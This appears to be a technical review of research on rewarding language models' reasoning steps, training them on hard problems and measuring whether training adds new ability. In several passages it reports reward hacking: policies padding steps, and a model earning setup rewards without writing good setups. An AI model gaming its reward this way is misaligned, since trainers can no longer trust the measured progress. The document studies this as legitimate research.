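Learned step scores need not have this form. If a process reward model gives a point for every correct step, a policy can collect points by listing true but unhelpful facts, such as that a rectangle's opposite sides are equal and its angles are right angles. If a model instead estimates V and the trainer rewards each step by the change in that estimate, the total reward is the final estimate minus the initial one. The policy can then gain by writing endings that the model overrates, unless the trainer replaces the final estimate with the verifier's verdict.

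This guarantee also limits how much a potential-based reward can help. If training credits each step with all the rewards that come after it, a potential-based reward adds Φ(end) − Φ(s) to the credit for a step taken from s. With Φ(end) fixed at 0, this amount is the same whichever step the policy writes next, so it can't favour one step over another on average. It can make the gradient estimate less noisy, but on a problem that the policy always fails, it adds no information about which steps are better. Similarly, Wiewiora (2011) proves that for methods that learn a table of values, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as changing the initial value estimates.

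The prover method avoids this by crediting each step only with its own immediate progress. This adds new information to training but loses the guarantee. Suppose one step leads the policy to certain success but leaves the prover with a 20% chance, while another gives both a 90% chance. If the prover had the same chance before either step and c is above about 0.14, the second step gets more credit even though it is worse for the policy. Setlur and colleagues keep the outcome reward in the formula partly because the prover's scores alone would push the policy towards imitating the prover.

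### Why DeepSeek abandoned process rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave them up for three reasons. First, it is hard to say what counts as a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to determine whether a step is correct, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labeling doesn't scale. Third, using a trained reward model leads to reward hacking, and the retraining this requires complicates the whole process. DeepSeek still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but found that their benefits didn't justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

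The worry about reward hacking still looks justified. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), for example, the process reward kept rising after the success rate had peaked and begun to fall. The cost of labelling is a weaker objection now, because PRIME needs only outcome labels and trains its scorer alongside the policy. Defining a step is still difficult, though PRIME partly avoids the problem by scoring tokens.

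*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a further reason: models might not learn to correct themselves if a reward controlled every step. This is plausible for labels based on the first error. In one rollout of the cafeteria example, the model began with 23 + 20 = 43, then corrected the mistake and reached 9. A scorer that stops at the first error would mark that rollout wrong from its first line.

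The guide also concludes, too strongly, that process reward models are unnecessary when answers are easy to verify. It reasons that comparing rollouts within a group already shows which strategies work, but the comparison can't show this when every rollout fails. More recent experiments have also improved on GRPO on problems with answer keys.

### Rewarding the correct part of a failed attempt

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use a process reward model only to find the first mistake in a failed rollout. Of the 3,000 failed rollouts they examined, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first mistake. On average, the correct part made up 34% of the steps.

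They also checked whether these beginnings were worth keeping. For 8 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, all 32 attempts from scratch failed, but at least one of the correct beginnings led to a right answer when the model continued it 32 times. Extra sampling alone could explain some of these successes, because continuing up to 32 beginnings 32 times each gives as many as 1,024 new attempts. A problem with a pass rate of 0.2% would yield at least one success only 6% of the time in 32 attempts from scratch, but 87% of the time in 1,024.

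Their training method is called Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). It works as follows:

1. The prompt tells the policy to number its steps, and a verifier checks the final answer.
2. If the answer is right, every token earns 1, whatever the process reward model would have made of the steps.
3. If the answer is wrong, the process reward model scores each step between 0 and 1. The first step to score below 0.8 counts as the first mistake.
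4. Tokens before the mistake earn 0.5 and the rest earn 0.
5. The trainer averages the rewards within each rollout, takes the mean of those averages over the group, and subtracts it from every token's reward.

Suppose four rollouts fail, and the correct beginnings that earn reward make up a half, a quarter, a quarter and none of their text. The rollouts' average rewards are 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 and 0, with a mean of 0.125. Tokens in the correct beginnings get an advantage of +0.375, and all other tokens get −0.125. GRPO would give every token in this group an advantage of zero.

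The reward had to be adjusted because the policy learned to split its work into many tiny steps, which placed more of the text before the first mistake. Withholding the reward from the last part of each correct beginning greatly reduced this splitting.

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models and compared VPPO with GRPO. They also tried a simpler use of the same kind of scores, which adds the average step score to the outcome reward for the whole rollout. In the table, pass@1 is an average over eight mathematics tests and pass@128 is for the 2024 and 2025 AIMEs:

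| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, averaged step scores | Pass@1, VPPO | Pass@128, GRPO | Pass@128, VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 49.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 53.3 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 | 68.1 | 70.6 |

VPPO improved both measures for all three models, while averaging the step scores lowered pass@1 every time. These results are compatible with DeepSeek's scepticism, because a process reward model can help or hurt depending on how the trainer uses it. Averaging gives every token in a rollout the same credit, including the tokens of the mistake. It also relies on the exact size of each score, whereas VPPO needs only the position of the first mistake. Chen and colleagues' *Spectral Policy Optimization* scores a failed rollout by its share of correct steps, but it also spreads the credit over the whole rollout.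 In these experiments, it did worse than GRPO on the two base models and about as well on the third model.

The gains are modest, with pass@1 rising by 1.4 to 1.9 points. The two AIMEs have 60 problems in total, so the largest gain in pass@128, 6.6 points, amounts to about four problems. For Qwen3-4B, VPPO was slightly behind GRPO at pass@8 and pass@16. All the models belong to one family. If a good process reward model is already available, VPPO adds little training time, since each step takes only about 1.1 times as long as with GRPO.

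VPPO rewards steps for being correct, so it can also reinforce steps that don't help solve the problem. Suppose one opening is correct but never leads to a solution, and another contains a false guess but leads to a right answer 40% of the time. The first opening's rollouts all fail, but it receives 0.5 in each of them. The second receives 1 when the rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise, or 0.4 on average, so training would reinforce the first opening more.

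### When step scores can help

Step scores help most when the policy gets partway through many problems and fails later, because outcome rewards give no credit for the correct early steps. Liu and colleagues prove this for a simplified tree of reasoning steps in which few paths are correct. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the depth of the tree under outcome rewards, but only roughly linearly when correct beginnings are rewarded. The result assumes that the scorer can recognise a correct beginning on problems the policy has never solved.

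Scores based on sampling can't provide this by themselves. VinePPO's scores were zero on the star graphs because no continuation succeeded, and such scores are usually zero when success is possible but rare. Suppose a step raises the chance of success tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. With 32 continuations sampled before the step and 32 after it, all 64 fail about 70% of the time, so both scores are zero and the improvement goes undetected.

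When few solutions succeed, a trained scorer can sometimes still reward good steps, because it may have learned from easier problems what a good step looks like. It is uncertain how well this carries over to much harder problems, where the scorer's errors are difficult to detect because there are few successful solutions to check its scores against.

If the trainer knows the final answer, there is a way to measure progress without waiting for the policy to reach it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, calculate how probable the model considers the reference answer after each token of its reasoning:

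progress = log( P(answer | reasoning after the token) / P(answer | reasoning before the token) )

If the probability the model assigns to the correct answer rises from 0.1% to 1%, the progress is log 10, or about 2.3, even if the model would almost never have written the answer itself. This measure needs no sampled continuations or step labels. It assumes that a rising probability reflects better reasoning, but the probability can also rise because the model has guessed what kind of number the question calls for. The measure also can't be used on problems whose answer nobody knows.

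## Using easier problems, hints and more samples to reach hard ones

A trainer can also keep the pass-or-fail reward and change what the policy trains on, so that some of its attempts succeed. Methods range from sampling a hard problem more often, which needs only a verifier, to supplying part of a worked solution.

### The Matthew effect

An average score can rise a lot while the hardest problems stay unsolved. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, found this when training the open base model Olmo 3 7B on mathematics. Its average score on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME rose during training. Based on the model's attempts before training, he classed a question as hard if the model had failed it all 32 times, and split the rest evenly into a medium group, with an average pass rate of 3.8%, and an easy group, with 22.7%.

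Most of the improvement came from the easy questions, which went from sometimes solved to mostly solved. By the end, most of the hard ones still had no success in 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. He proposes a remedy for the hard problems, called Never Give Up, and applies it to mathematics and programming.

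The way GRPO works explains at least part of the effect. A group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success 98% of the time when the pass rate is 22.7%, but only 46% of the time when it is 3.8%, so most updates come from problems that the policy can already solve sometimes.

Thirty-two failures don't prove that the model can't solve a question, though. If it solves a question 2% of the time, it has about an even chance of failing all 32 attempts. The hard group probably includes both questions that need more attempts and questions that the model can't solve at all.

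### Spending more samples on unsolved problems

Trainers commonly give every problem the same number of rollouts, which wastes many of them on problems the policy has nearly learned. Suppose a training set has 80 problems with a pass rate of 50% and 20 with a pass rate of 0.5%. With 16 rollouts per problem, the policy solves an average of only 1.5 of the 20 hard problems at least once. If the trainer cuts the easier problems to 4 rollouts each and gives the rest to the hard ones, each hard problem gets 64 rollouts and the average rises to 5.5. The total is still 1,600 rollouts, and on average seven in eight of the easier problems still have both a success and a failure.

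The policy may not learn much from a rare success, even when extra sampling produces one. Under GRPO, the advantage of a lone success rises from 3.87 in a group of 16 to 32 in a group of 1,024, but clipping limits how far it can move the policy. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) raised the upper clipping limit while training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on hard problems, so that rare successes would change the policy more. The policy's choice of tokens became increasingly random, and it solved hardly any additional problems. A bonus for varied writing and a direct reward for pass@k failed in much the same way. An objective similar to the pass@k reward also failed on the star graphs.

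Some hard problems may just need more training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming problems on which success came suddenly, sometimes after hundreds or thousands of training steps per problem. In a large mixed training set, each of these problems comes up too rarely for that to happen. The paper describes two remedies as promising: storing successful rollouts for reuse, and adding a warm-up stage with graded rewards. But more training won't help with the problems described in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, which the model fails to learn even though it occasionally solves them.

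### Adding easier problems

The policy can solve easier problems with fewer samples, and it may apply what it learns from them to harder ones. Prakash and Buvanesh found that this worked on the star graphs when the easier graphs required the same search as the harder ones.

Problems taken from ordinary mathematics collections seem to have less in common. Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 easier ones, which it initially solved about 30% of the time. Its pass@32 on the hard problems rose faster at first than when it trained on those problems alone, but levelled off lower. When the added problems were easier still, with a pass rate of about 60%, the model solved even fewer of the hard ones.

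They attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the problems that already earn rewards and neglects the others. This can happen because the policy uses the same parameters for every problem. In a test with one hard problem and one easy one, the policy learned the hard problem far more slowly when the easy one was unrelated than when it trained on the hard problem alone. An equally easy but closely related problem did much less harm.

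*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives another reason for caution about easy problems, because training on them lowered pass@k. Training only on hard problems steadily raised pass@128 on problems that the base model had never solved. Lucky attempts could explain an immediate jump from zero on those problems, but not an increase that continues throughout training. When hard-only training went on for long, overall pass@128 still fell, mainly because the model lost the ability to solve problems it could solve before. An average over all problems would therefore have hidden the progress on the hard ones.

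One compromise is to start with easy problems, which *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* reports are important early in training but need to be phased out. This requires a series of problems that leads up to the hard ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* points out that many hard problems have no natural series and that adding loosely related problems can fail to help. Trainers can sometimes build a series by chaining short problems so that each one depends on the previous answer. This lets them control the length precisely, but the chained problems can teach only what the short ones contain.

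### Starting from part of a known solution

If a problem already has a known solution, training can start the policy near the end of that solution and move the starting point back as the policy improves. Researchers applied this method, called a reverse curriculum, to language-model reasoning in 2024. In the earlier ten-step example, the policy succeeds about once in 170,000 attempts from the beginning, but 30% of the time when given the first nine steps. Once it has learned the last step, the trainer can withhold the ninth as well. Amani and colleagues used a similar remedy for the check-bit puzzle.

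Qu and colleagues' method, POPE, gives the model one fixed opening from a worked solution to each problem. They selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts and took a worked solution to each, such as one written by a person. They tried openings of several lengths and kept the shortest from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. *Reinforcement Learning With Hints*, an article about the method, gives the example of a geometry problem, for which the opening might be an instruction to draw an auxiliary triangle and apply the Pythagorean theorem.

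The policy then trains on equal numbers of problems with and without the opening. It learns only from the text it writes itself, not the opening. Qu and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on the written solutions damaged the model. After many passes through the data, the model memorised the solutions and stopped exploring, while after only a few it couldn't write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions.

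They argue that practice with an opening helps even when the opening is missing because the policy first learns to finish from a promising intermediate point, and afterwards only has to get near that point by itself. Reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so the rollouts with an opening also revisit steps closer to the start of the problem. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or mention anything in the opening. It then solved more problems with the opening, but its pass@32 without one was lower, as their explanation predicts.

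POPE solved 10% more of the hard training problems than standard reinforcement learning, as measured by pass@16. On the 2025 AIME and the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, it reached up to 58% at pass@1 and 83% at pass@16, compared with 48% and 77% for the starting model. These gains over the starting model include whatever ordinary GRPO would have gained. Giving the model the opening of a solution also overcame most of the interference from easy problems, so pass@32 on the hard problems kept rising even when the training set included both.

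A hint can also be much vaguer than an opening. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes NuRL, a method that adds a hint only when every rollout on a problem has failed, then samples a new group. The best hints named the knowledge the problem required without giving any steps or the answer. The model could write useful hints for itself, though hints from a stronger model worked better.

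### Rewriting the question

*Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) makes a hard problem easier by changing the form of the question. One problem asks for the largest number of cells in a 9 × 9 board that someone can cut along both diagonals without the board falling apart. The answer is 21. The easiest version offers four choices (18, 21, 24 and 15), the next offers ten, the third reveals some of the answer's digits, and the last is the original question. The model always has to write the number instead of a letter. Each problem moves to the next harder version when the model gets at least half of its attempts right.

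Multiple choice makes correct answers more common but less informative. The starting model failed each original problem in all 64 attempts but got 33.8% of the four-choice versions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. If the model either worked out the answer or guessed, it worked out only about 12% of the answers, and roughly two-thirds of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Training can still make progress because working out the answer succeeds more often than guessing, and the later levels make guessing much less likely to succeed. Mixing question forms also seems to matter. When the team fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to four-choice questions alone, its score on a separate set of hard problems fell from 15.7% to 14.8%. Adding the hidden-digit versions raised it to 18.4%.

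The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct on 958 hard problems. In the table, the hard problems are ones that the Qwen model had failed 64 times, and the last column for each model is the average of five other tests, mostly of mathematics and science:

| Training | Qwen, hard problems (%) | Qwen, other tests (%) | Llama, hard problems (%) | Llama, other tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
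| None | 0.0 | 43.1 | 0.0 | 15.9 |
| GRPO | 6.4 | 39.4 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| NuRL, abstract hints | 7.7 | 41.9 | 1.4 | 17.1 |
| NuRL, partial solutions | 6.5 | 41.3 | 1.0 | 16.3 |
| Cog-DRIFT | 10.1 | 47.1 | 8.6 | 19.6 |

Cog-DRIFT beat GRPO on the hard problems by 3.7 points with Qwen and by 8.6 with Llama. The Llama result is more convincing because GRPO alone achieved nothing there. With Qwen, plain GRPO reached 6.4% on problems that should have given it no signal. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may come from the same peculiarity that lets Qwen models improve with random rewards, or from a few lucky successes that had a large effect. The gains at high k are small: Cog-DRIFT's pass@128 exceeded the starting model's by 3.33 points on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which is one question out of 30 each time.

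A problem can also have a pass rate of zero because the question is faulty. If it refers to a missing diagram, for example, extra rollouts are wasted. Their first selection contained 8,922 problems that the Qwen model had failed 64 times, and GPT-5.4 judged about a third of these incomplete or unanswerable. They kept only the 958 for which GPT-5.4's own most common answer matched the answer key. Llama scored 32.2% on MATH-500 after training on those, compared with 24.2% after training on all 8,922, while the Qwen model's score hardly changed.

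Cog-DRIFT needs the correct answer to each problem, but not a worked solution. The answer has to appear among the choices and supply the visible digits. The Qwen model wrote the new versions itself.

### Splitting a solution into checkable questions

Competition problems often come in several parts, with the earlier parts preparing for the last. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCRL, a method that converts hard problems into this form. A separate language model reads a reference solution and writes three easier questions that lead up to the original, each with an answer that a verifier can check. The policy sees all four questions at once and answers them in order in a single rollout.

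The earlier problem about a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 24 could become three questions: what the two sides add up to (10), what their squares add up to (52), and how long the diagonal is (√52). Suppose four rollouts all get the diagonal wrong. Three of them answer the first question correctly, and one of those also answers the second. GRPO on the original problem would give every rollout an advantage of zero. SCRL calculates a separate advantage for each question:

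| Question | Correct rollouts out of 4 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the sides | 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Sum of the squares | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Diagonal | 0 | – | 0 |

Each answer's advantage applies only to its own tokens. Credit stops at the first wrong answer, so a rollout that gets questions 1, 2 and 4 right earns credit for only the first two. Half of each group is ordinary attempts at the original problem, because the policy will have to solve problems in that form after training.

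Jiang and colleagues prove that when a problem is very hard, the weakest part of GRPO's learning signal shrinks in proportion to the pass rate, and that the subproblems keep it above a fixed level. The proof assumes that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails each of the earlier questions. It covers only the strength of the signal, and a strong signal on the earlier questions doesn't guarantee progress on the last one.

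After training on 1,024 hard competition problems, three models averaged higher scores on seven mathematics tests with SCRL than with GRPO. The average rose from 30.9% to 35.0% for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 36.4% to 38.3% for Qwen3-14B-Base and from 15.7% to 16.4% for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. On three of the harder tests, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 3.7 points at pass@1 and 4.6 at pass@64.

Partial credit seems to explain little of this. Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base in several other ways and compared the averages on five of the tests:

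| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the 1,024 problems | 40.3 |
| GRPO on 4,096 hard problems | 41.2 |
| GRPO on a set of 4,096 subproblems | 41.7 |
| Questions shown together, credit for every correct answer | 41.9 |
| Questions shown together, credit for the last answer only | 43.9 |
| Questions shown together, credit up to the first wrong answer (SCRL) | 44.2 |

Showing the policy the sequence of questions and rewarding only the last answer gave 3.6 of the 3.9 points. The questions act as a hint because they lay out the steps to the solution without giving the result of any step. Crediting every correct answer was worse than crediting only the last. The 0.3-point difference between the best two methods is too small to show that the finer credit helped.

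The quality of the questions mattered more. When the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote them instead of DeepSeek-V3.2, the gain over GRPO fell from 3.9 to 2.7 points, even though the weaker model had the reference solution.

### Problems that nobody has solved

POPE and SCRL both depend on a worked solution. Cog-DRIFT can work without one but still needs the final answer. Even hints that a model writes for itself can depend on the answer, since the NuRL hints in Chen and colleagues' comparison came from explanations of it. This isn't a major obstacle in training, because mathematics has many solved problems. But an open problem has no known solution to take an opening from, and nobody knows which number to include among the choices.

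Extra sampling and easier variants can still be used if the verifier can work without an answer key, as proof checkers and program tests can. AlphaProof could train on variants of each Olympiad problem because Lean can check a new proof without a known one to compare it with. A matcher that compares a final number with a reference is useless when the number is unknown, however many rollouts the trainer samples.

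Choosing useful variants is difficult for the star graphs, and it is harder when nobody knows a solution. For an open conjecture, people can propose special cases and intermediate claims, and a proof checker can verify the policy's proofs of them, but nobody knows in advance whether those claims will lead to the full result.

Hints could still help indirectly if training with them on solved problems made a policy better at unsolved ones. The comparison with Cog-DRIFT gives mixed evidence, since both kinds of NuRL hint raised the Qwen model's score on the hard training problems but lowered its average on the other tests.

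## Whether training lets a model solve new problems

Training with hints, easier versions or subproblems can teach a model to solve problems it had failed dozens of times. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such gains. Some think outcome rewards mainly make a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. They call this sharpening, because training concentrates the policy's probability on fewer answers. Others think training can also teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, if it lasts long enough or targets the right problems. If reinforcement learning only sharpens, a developer who wants a model to solve harder problems must get the new reasoning elsewhere, such as from further pretraining or a stronger model's solutions.

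### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images, giving each model up to 1,024 attempts at a problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

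Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of 100 problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves 90 of them in 60% of attempts and the other ten in 0.1%. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 54%, but its pass@256 falls from 99% to 92%.

Yue and colleagues also examined whether the trained models' solutions were new. Base models could already solve nearly every 2024 AIME problem that their trained versions solved. On two AIME problems, the base model assigned the trained model's solutions probabilities similar to those of its own most likely outputs. When they sampled the trained model more randomly, so that its output was as varied as the base model's, it still scored below the base model at large k. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored above its base model at both small and large k.

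ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for much longer than usual, reached the opposite conclusion. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, it found that prolonged training increased coverage on synthetic reasoning tasks and in other unfamiliar areas where the base model was weak. Both results could be right. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which feature heavily in pretraining, so their base models had more coverage to lose and perhaps less to gain.

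### Why researchers dispute pass@k

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k on the AIME as well as on multiple-choice questions. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems at k = 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. On the AIME, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. On GSM8K, the base model had one for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Luck therefore can't explain the whole result, although the AIME check covered very few problems.

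Some researchers prefer a smaller k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer. But a small k can't reveal the rare successes that the dispute is about.

Another remedy is to count an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines such a measure, CoT-Pass@k, which uses a language model to judge the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a weakness in this judging. When researchers inserted errors into the reasoning of correct solutions, the judges accepted almost as many solutions as before.

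Pass@k with a large k also doesn't measure how reliably a model solves a problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the example with 100 problems, the base model covers all of them at τ = 1% but none at τ = 50%, while the trained model covers 90 at both levels. Someone who can easily check many attempts might prefer the base model, but almost anyone else would prefer the trained one.

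The harder difficulty is that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so no clear line separates what it can and can't write. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a practical test, in which a model has gained something new if it solves problems it couldn't solve before training with the same large number of attempts. In the ten-step problem from earlier, if training raises the chance of getting each step right from 0.3 to 0.8, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts rises from 0.15% to almost 100%. The model would pass the test, but it already got each step right 30% of the time before training, so people who agree on these numbers could still disagree about whether to call the change sharpening.

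### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, asks where the gains in pass@1 come from. He compared 20 released models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with the models they started from, all of which already wrote long chains of thought. He gave each model eight attempts at each physics and mathematics problem, with a fixed token limit.

An attempt that runs out of tokens scores zero, so

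pass@1 = (share of attempts that finish) × (share of finished attempts that are right)

Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a score of 49.5%. Yang's method attributes 16.5 points of the 19.5-point gain to finishing more often and 3 to higher reliability, which is the share of finished attempts that are right.

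Yang separates out a third part, called reach, which is the trained model's score on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Eight failures can easily be bad luck, so he subtracts the base model's score on problems where the trained model failed all eight.

The table gives the average gains in physics, in percentage points, when each model could use the same number of tokens as in its training:

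| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose base model often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| 16 whose base model nearly always finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All 20 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Reach added 0.3 points on average, and at most 2.1 on any of the four problem sets. With tighter limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change. Giving the base models more tokens closed most of that gap without training.

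Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The base model could solve most of them with more attempts, and others differed only in how the model wrote the answer. Five remained as real differences in physics. He then looked at problems that the base model solved in one to four of its eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. A language model identified 26 steps that had made the difference and found all of them in the base model's other attempts. In 17 cases, the base model's wrong attempts had included the step but had not carried it through.

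The definition of reach excludes some possible new abilities. If the base model never solved a problem but left some attempts unfinished, Yang counts the gain as finishing or reliability rather than reach. Such problems account for about a tenth of the gain in models whose base usually finished, and about a third in the others. Even with a limit of about 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of the ones that the trained models got right. Counting these problems as new would raise the reach of ProRL v2, a later model from the ProRL project, to 6.7 points at its training limit of about 8,000 tokens. ProRL v2 also produced two of the five confirmed physics solutions. The evidence of learning something new is therefore strongest for ProRL v2, which trained for unusually long, although across all the models the number of training steps hardly predicted reach.

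Becoming more reliable can also involve a substantial change in behaviour. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) describes a test in which researchers changed one digit in a partly written solution and asked the model to continue. The base model recovered and reached the right answer 8.8% of the time. Pushing it to write more raised this to at most 17.9%, while 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised it to 43–53%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Together, these results may mean that the base model already registers many of its mistakes and that training teaches it to act on them.

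### Supplying the missing knowledge

If sharpening happens because a model lacks some piece of knowledge, supplying that knowledge during training might help. Yang tested this on physics problems with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an 8-billion-parameter model. Many physics problems require a setup before any algebra, such as deciding which law applies and which effects to ignore. He chose 160 hard training problems, of which the model solved at most 16 in eight attempts, and tried five ways of supplying the setup.

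Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score on separate hard problems from 16% to 26%, almost entirely because the model finished more often. Putting a hint in the prompt scored one point higher than ordinary reinforcement learning, which is within the margin of error. Training on a teacher's full derivations scored five points lower, and a method based on written setups scored three points lower. After fine-tuning, the model began nearly every solution with questions about the setup, but its score stayed at the base level. The fifth method rewarded good setups directly, and the model learned to get high rewards without writing good setups.

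In another run, Yang trained the model repeatedly on 60 hard problems. Its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but it did not improve on 293 other hard problems or on the separate test. This suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve particular hard problems without teaching it much that carries over to others.

The experiment used at most 60 updates and ran each method that supplied knowledge only once, so it could have missed a gain of two or three points. ProRL v2 trained about fifty times as long, so the result is weak evidence of what hints could do in a large training run.

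### Correct answers that training pushes out

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, divides a model's errors by what it would take to correct them. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 150 steps of GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, with 16 attempts per problem. The figures are percentages of all single attempts:

| What would correct the error | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling less randomly | 12.7 | 4.3 |
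| Taking the most common of 16 answers | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| Picking out a correct answer that is not the most common | 15.6 | 16.8 |
| Nothing, since all 16 answers are wrong | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Total | 61.2 | 48.6 |

The entire improvement came from reducing errors that a user could have reduced without training, by sampling less randomly or taking a majority vote among several sampled answers. Errors became slightly more common on problems where the correct answer was in the minority.

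Fan explains this with a group of problems that the model can't yet tell apart. Suppose the answer is A for 70% of them and B for the other 30%, which contain a subtle extra condition. If the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it is right in 58% of attempts. If it always answers A, it is right in 70%, so a reward for correct answers pushes it towards always answering A. But then it never solves the B problems, whereas with the 70/30 split it had a 99.7% chance of solving each one at least once in 16 attempts. It also no longer produces the correct attempts from which it might have learned to recognise the extra condition.

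Let q(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a. Fan shows that

pass@1 = ½ · Brier score + ½ · sum over all answers of q(a)²

The Brier score, a standard measure of probabilistic predictions, is highest on average when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is correct, which in the example is the 70/30 split. The sum is the probability that two attempts give the same answer, so it rises as the model becomes more consistent, whether or not it is right. On any single problem, the reward still favours the correct answer. The harm arises because problems share parameters, and greater consistency helps on the many problems where the most common answer is already correct.

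Fan proposes leaving out the second term for most of the training, but has tested this only in simulations. His measurements also don't show whether the same problems stayed unsolved. The share of problems with 16 wrong answers was 16.4% both before and after training, but the model might have started solving some of these problems and stopped solving an equal number of others.

### New solutions hidden by losses

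Researchers who track individual problems find gains and losses that nearly cancel. In one comparison in *Flat-RLVR* (2026), GRPO enabled a model to solve 5.4% of problems that it could not solve before, but the model lost the ability to solve 6.3% that it had been able to solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems lost as well as the final score, because a higher pass@1 can hide these losses.

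Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 7,500 problems for 20 passes. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but by the end it had lost the ability to solve a larger number. Most of the benefit came early. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, the average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

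They argue that ordinary training almost inevitably produces this pattern. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the pass rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Further updates on that problem can raise pass@1 but can hardly raise pass@256, and they may make the model's solutions less varied. To test this, they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO produces no useful update from such groups, so they used a simpler method that gives each failed attempt a reward of −1 and makes it less probable. Pass@256 on the difficult tests rose above the base model's, while updates on problems with more successes lowered it. This is good evidence that the choice of problems matters, though it comes from one model and one training set.

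*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* supports the same conclusion with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. After 512 steps, pass@128 depended on which problems the model had trained on:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench (%) | Minerva (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |

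Training on hard problems produces tiny overall gains, and the resulting model still scores below its base model on Minerva. The steady rise described earlier, on problems the base model had never solved, is stronger evidence that training lets a model solve new problems. But the researchers made the task somewhat easier by leaving out training problems that stayed unsolved after ordinary training, so the hard group contained only problems that reinforcement learning could solve.

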